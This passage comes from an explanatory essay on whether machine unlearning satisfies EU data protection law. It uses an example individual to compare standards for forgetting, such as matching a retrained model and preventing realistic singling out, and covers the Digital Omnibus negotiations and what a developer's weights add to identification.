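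The legal definition of personal data could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that under one amendment to Article 4, data would not necessarily have been personal even if somebody could use them to identify an individual. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

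The member states announced their own position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once it has agreed on its position. In its October analysis, *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments proposed there on the GDPR and related privacy rules. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing definition continues to apply for now.

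### Realistic means of singling out

A standard based on singling out comes closest to this legal test and to what Ilse probably cares about. She would mind if a stranger could work out her name from her description, whatever made that possible, but she may not mind if the weights contain traces of her data that nobody can use.

The three standards give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| How the unlearned model behaves | Silent about her? | Matches retrained model? | Prevents realistic singling out? |
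|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise her name, but names her from a description in 70 answers out of 100 | No | No | No |
| Gives her surname in 7 answers out of 100 | No | Yes, on this test | Perhaps not |
| Never names her, but gives the year of her bankruptcy | No | No | Perhaps not |
| Refuses every question about her | Yes | No | Only while the refusals hold |

The second row assumes that the reference model gives her surname about as often. A rate of 7 per cent can still reveal the surname, because a user can ask many times. If no other surname appears in more than 2 per cent of answers, 300 attempts would produce "Marend" about 21 times and the next most common name at most about 6 times. The user could pick out the right surname for very little money, and could do the same with the retrained model. In the third row, the year could help somebody find her in a bankruptcy register.

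This standard is also the hardest to meet. Blocking every inference can mean deleting facts about Jonas or Pieter Marend, which considerably damages the model's other knowledge. Success also depends on information the developer doesn't control. If the local newspaper puts its 2009 archive online next year, a description that is harmless today could identify Ilse, even though nobody has changed the model. A developer therefore can't rely on a single test.

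People can also disagree about what counts as "realistic". A journalist or a former business partner might know far more about Ilse than an ordinary user. A test has a clear result only if the developer states what the user knows, which tools the user has and how many attempts are allowed, and the retrained-model standard doesn't need these assumptions.

### What the developer adds

One way to limit this responsibility is to hold the developer to account only for what its weights add. Here is an invented example of how often a user with Ilse's description manages to find her name:

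| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search engine, no model | 40% |
| Retrained model with search | 60% |
| Unlearned model with search | 62% |
| Original model with search | 75% |

Ilse's data added 15 percentage points to the original model's result compared with the retrained model's, and unlearning removed 13 of them. On the narrow view, the developer is responsible only for the remaining 2. The other 60 points come from the web, facts about other people and the model's general ability to search, none of which the developer took from documents about Ilse. Her practice published its own website, and it would be odd to say that a model had failed to forget her because it could read that site.

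But the answer depends on the baseline. The unlearned model still adds 22 points compared with an ordinary search engine, and that difference matters more to Ilse than where it came from. The Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled that the information needed to identify someone doesn't all have to be held by one person. A developer therefore can't dismiss a nameless detail in the weights just because a user needs the web to connect it with Ilse.

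The two views fit different parts of the system. It makes sense to judge an unlearning method against the retrained model, because changing the weights can only remove what training put there. The 20 points that the retrained model adds to ordinary search come from a product that the same company may operate, and the company can reduce them by restricting the search tool or the model's answers. The EDPB's opinion also distinguishes a model from the system around it.

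Proving what the weights add is difficult. Bogen and colleagues discuss a similar defence in copyright cases, in which a developer argues that the model would have produced the same picture without the artist's work. They call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because other copies or imitations of the work may remain in the training data. They also warn that a difference between two models' outputs doesn't prove that one artist's work caused it, because two models trained on identical data can produce different outputs.

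Both problems would arise with Ilse. If a retrained model names her, its training data may have included a copied article that the developer missed, and one pair of models could differ by chance. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the controller must be able to show that it complies with the rules. A developer that says its weights add nothing about Ilse would therefore need evidence. The most direct evidence would come from retraining several models, which the developer probably can't afford.
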